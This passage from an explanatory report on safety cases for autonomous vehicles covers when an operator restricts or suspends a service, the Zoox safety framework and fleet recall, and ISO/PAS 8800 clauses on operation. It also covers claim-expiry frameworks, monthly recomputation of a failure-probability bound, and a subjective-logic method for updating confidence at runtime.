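**An unlisted condition has appeared.** If the buses can detect it, the operator can exclude it at once, then add it to the list and test it. If they can't detect it, they will still drive in it even if the operator excludes it on paper.

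If nobody can say where the failures come from, the operator has no condition to exclude and should suspend the service. The operator should also suspend it if the team finds that the buses have been running an untested version, unless they can go back to the tested one.

Ratiu and colleagues list a similar range of restrictions, from lower speed to geofencing and, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet. In this example, lower speed may make a misclassification less dangerous, but it does not reduce the classifier's failure probability. A slower bus may be safe enough, but the operator needs a different argument to show it.

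They also point out that the indicators can be inadequate, and suggest monitoring their adequacy too. If a bus hits someone before any indicator has crossed its threshold, the operator has learned both that the bus failed and that the indicators have a gap.

### Updating claims in service

Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) notes that the United States has no federal performance standards for autonomous vehicles, so developers largely decide when their cars are safe enough. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, describes its method in CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026). Zoox estimates miles per collision, injury and death, partly from simulations weighted by how its fleet drives. It updates the safety case before any safety-relevant change to software, hardware or operations, and releases the change only if the estimate meets its targets. If unexpected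 events raise the risk too far, Zoox may restrict, pause or ground the fleet.

This resembles the buses' claim in its weighting and release rule. However, the article gives no numerical targets and does not explain how Zoox allows for uncertainty in the weights, and a reader would need both to check the result.

*Zoox has shown its safety workings* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the framework appeared three weeks after Zoox had recalled every robotaxi it owned. The company's safety committee decided on the recall on July 7, according to the first version of the recall report published by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026). Zoox then strengthened its existing measures for keeping cars away from active fire scenes and released new software on July 15, according to the later version. This order is sensible because an operator can usually narrow the operating conditions faster than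 it can correct and test the software. Zoox already had measures for fire scenes, so the case also shows that listing a condition does not guarantee that the system handles it.

A further check, described in Waymo (2025), is to compare results after deployment with the predictions made before it. The bus operator could do the same by labelling a random sample each month. If the failure rate in that sample is clearly above 0.003, at least one side-claim is wrong, even if no other indicator shows which one.

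For cars, clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers measures during operation, including periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, field data, countermeasures, and re-training followed by new validation and approval. According to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), the ISO/PAS 8800 clause on assurance arguments also notes that some operating conditions may affect whether an argument is valid. The paper adds that ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a fault, requires a way to update the system in the field.

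More general frameworks limit how long a claim stays valid. *R-BED* attaches an expiry date and a list of invalidating conditions to each authorisation, rather than requiring operators to rerun every test continuously. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), monitoring findings can send a system back to earlier phases of the assurance process. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for every certification to define which changes are material enough to require a new evaluation, but acknowledges that there is no consensus on such thresholds for frontier AI. A numerical claim makes some of these thresholds easier to define, because a change in the mix is material if it pushes the recomputed bound above the limit.

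If the operator recomputes the bound every month with a new log, each month's profile bounds have their own 2.5% chance of being wrong. Over a year, the chance that at least one of the twelve claims is too optimistic could reach 32.5%, including 2.5% for the tests they share. To keep that chance at 5%, the engineers can divide the profile's 2.5% among the twelve months. With 3,000 inputs a month, the bound then rises from 0.0029 to 0.0038. Logging 5,000 inputs a month brings the bound back to 0.0029.

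Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, propose a quicker way to update confidence in a claim. They express confidence as shares of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. Their example is a detector that found 2,334 traffic cones in tests and missed 106. With so much data, another miss would lower the expected detection rate by only 0.04 percentage points under an ordinary Bayesian update. To react faster, their rule moves belief to disbelief as soon as an indicator crosses its threshold, and rebuilds belief gradually while the indicator stays within the threshold. The bus operator can use the resulting number to decide when to act, but it is not a confidence level for a failure probability, so it cannot replace the recomputed bound.
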